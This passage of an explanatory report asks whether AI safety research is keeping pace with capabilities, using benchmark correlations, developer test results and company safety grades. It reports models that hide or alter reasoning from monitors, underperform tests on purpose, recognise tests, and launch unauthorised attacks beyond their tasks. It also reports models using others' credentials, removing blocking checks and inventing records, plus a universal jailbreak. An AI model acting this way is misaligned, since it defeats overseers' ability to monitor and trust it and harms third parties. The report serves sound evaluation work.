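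When scores on a safety test rise with general capability, a developer can raise them just by training a bigger model, so a higher score alone doesn't show separate progress on safety. Suppose models usually gain 8 points on a truthfulness test for every 10 points of capability. If a new model gains 20 points of capability and 16 of truthfulness, there is no sign that safety research contributed. If it gains 22 points of truthfulness, only the extra 6 need another explanation. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting expected gains, like the 16 points here, as advances in safety.

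The correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the better scores, since rich developers may put more money into both capability and safety training. Ren and colleagues partly address this by testing base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 70%. Users do benefit from a model that makes fewer mistakes. But the same increase in capability doesn't necessarily lower the overall risk, because it also gives the model more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

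Later evidence supports parts of the study but doesn't fully replicate it. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues were citing GPQA as evidence of growing capabilities, which fits the study's finding that GPQA isn't really a safety test. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models for cheating on hacking tasks and found rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability. AISI thinks the way developers train a model substantially affects how often it cheats. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' result that how a model tends to behave can vary separately from what it knows, but five models from two companies are too few to establish a correlation.

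Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ widely in how safely they act as agents, and that freely downloadable models do worst. Those models are usually less capable too, so the result doesn't separate safety from capability.

### Better behaviour, less visible reasoning

The strongest signs of progress concern particular methods and models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could study the model's inner workings and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Access to the training data helped, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success. The teams also knew that there was something to find, which developers of a real model may not know.

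OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provides evidence on both sides. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| More serious signs of misalignment in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol | OpenAI |
| Changes its visible reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
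| Completes an unauthorised attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI |

The second row matters because developers often monitor a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor can learn less from that text if the model can easily change it. OpenAI tested this ability on more than 13,000 tasks, and GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded only 1.7% of the time. The percentages are for medium-length reasoning.

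When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning. OpenAI also found cases in which Astra deliberately did badly on a test. OpenAI says this doesn't mean that Astra routinely deceives users, and it is looking into other ways to monitor models, such as interpretability methods that read the activity inside them. If these methods work, they could partly make up for the reasoning that monitors can no longer read.

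No one outside OpenAI appears to have checked its two results in the table. The result about visible reasoning is easier to believe, because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing it. The halving of misalignment is good news, but it needs independent confirmation.

AISI, which is outside the company, tested whether models would go beyond an authorised hacking task and attack other people's software by slipping malicious code into projects that software relies on. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but ignored them. The attacks became much less common when AISI stated that anything not listed was off limits.

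A model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, so the rise from 6.3% for Sol to 29.2% for Astra doesn't prove that Astra is more willing to break rules. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. The models would then be equally willing to break rules, but Astra would be far more dangerous. Safety training that only keeps the rate of bad behaviour steady therefore isn't enough to keep pace with capabilities.

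Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on a similar problem. OpenAI shelved its October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI found the problem before release, but it had still trained a model that it couldn't make safe enough in time. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was.

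### Models that recognise tests

Comparing one generation of models with the next requires tests that work equally well for both, which is becoming less likely. The preface to Stanford HAI's 2026 *AI Index report* warns that measurements of AI are "increasingly difficult to rely on". Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

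OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that each generation of OpenAI's models is better than the last at spotting signs of a test, such as made-up data or tools that give inconsistent answers.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is testing them.

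This may be because the models misidentified the test's purpose. Those that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Those that identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and six models are a small sample, so the exact gap is uncertain.

If this explanation is right, a model's score can improve without any change in its values. Suppose an older model guesses the purpose correctly in 30% of its attempts and makes the opposite guess in the rest. With the success rates above, it would score about 34%. A newer model that guesses correctly 80% of the time would score about 54%, even if it behaved exactly like the older one whenever both made the same guess.

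OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of real use and AI "auditors" that search for bad behaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. However, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such audits don't show how common a problem is in normal use. An auditor with more computing power may also find more faults even when the model is no less safe.

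### Grades for the companies

Outsiders can compare developers' precautions more easily than the behaviour of their models. Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of seven experts to grade AI companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The table compares the overall scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

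| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

For the seven companies in both editions, the average rose from 1.40 to 1.47 in a year, a small change that could easily be due to the new set of indicators. Since the winter 2025 edition, only Meta's grade has risen, while four companies' grades have fallen. So the companies' precautions have hardly improved on this measure, while their models have become much more capable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic,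 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

The index is an outside assessment, but not a neutral one. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes it, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The grading panel includes Stuart Russell, who signed the extinction statement, and the head of Encode, which helped organise the July letter from AI company employees. The panel's low grades for existential safety partly reflect its members' view of how great the danger is.

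Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its AI Safety Index, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral says the index doesn't suit the way it develops models. The grades also don't certify how safely any model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra.

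### How much outsiders can check

In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Even less is known about many products built on top of these models. A team led from the University of Cambridge examined 30 AI agents available by December 2025. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026). Some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

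The tools for containing AI also seem to be improving too slowly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that computer security will probably need years before it can reliably contain capable models, while capabilities are advancing much faster. AISI has warned British policymakers that monitoring of AI models is falling behind, according to a report from The Decoder relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. These are expert judgements, but neither group has quantified the gap.

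### What would settle the question?

Effort on safety research would be fairly easy to measure if developers cooperated. They could report how much computing power and staff time they spend on it, with an outside auditor applying the same definition of safety research to all of them. Work that makes models both safer and more useful should be counted separately.

Independent evaluators could measure the results of safety research by giving successive models the same kinds of tasks, keeping the exact tasks secret, and comparing behaviour on them with behaviour in real use. They could then check whether a new model behaves better than its capability alone would predict, as Ren and colleagues recommend in principle. Evaluators should also count attempts to misbehave separately from successes, so that a model doesn't look less obedient just because it is more skilful.

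Whether safety research is keeping pace depends partly on how often models misbehave and how much they are used. The danger can grow even as the rate of misbehaviour falls. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much work, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

The closest counterpart to METR's time horizon would be an "oversight horizon", the length of the longest tasks on which a developer's monitoring still catches 99% of sabotage. To measure it, evaluators could instruct a model to sabotage tasks of different lengths and record how often the monitoring catches it. If the oversight horizon grew as quickly as METR's time horizon, that would be the best evidence so far that safety research is keeping pace, at least with the kinds of sabotage that evaluators tested.
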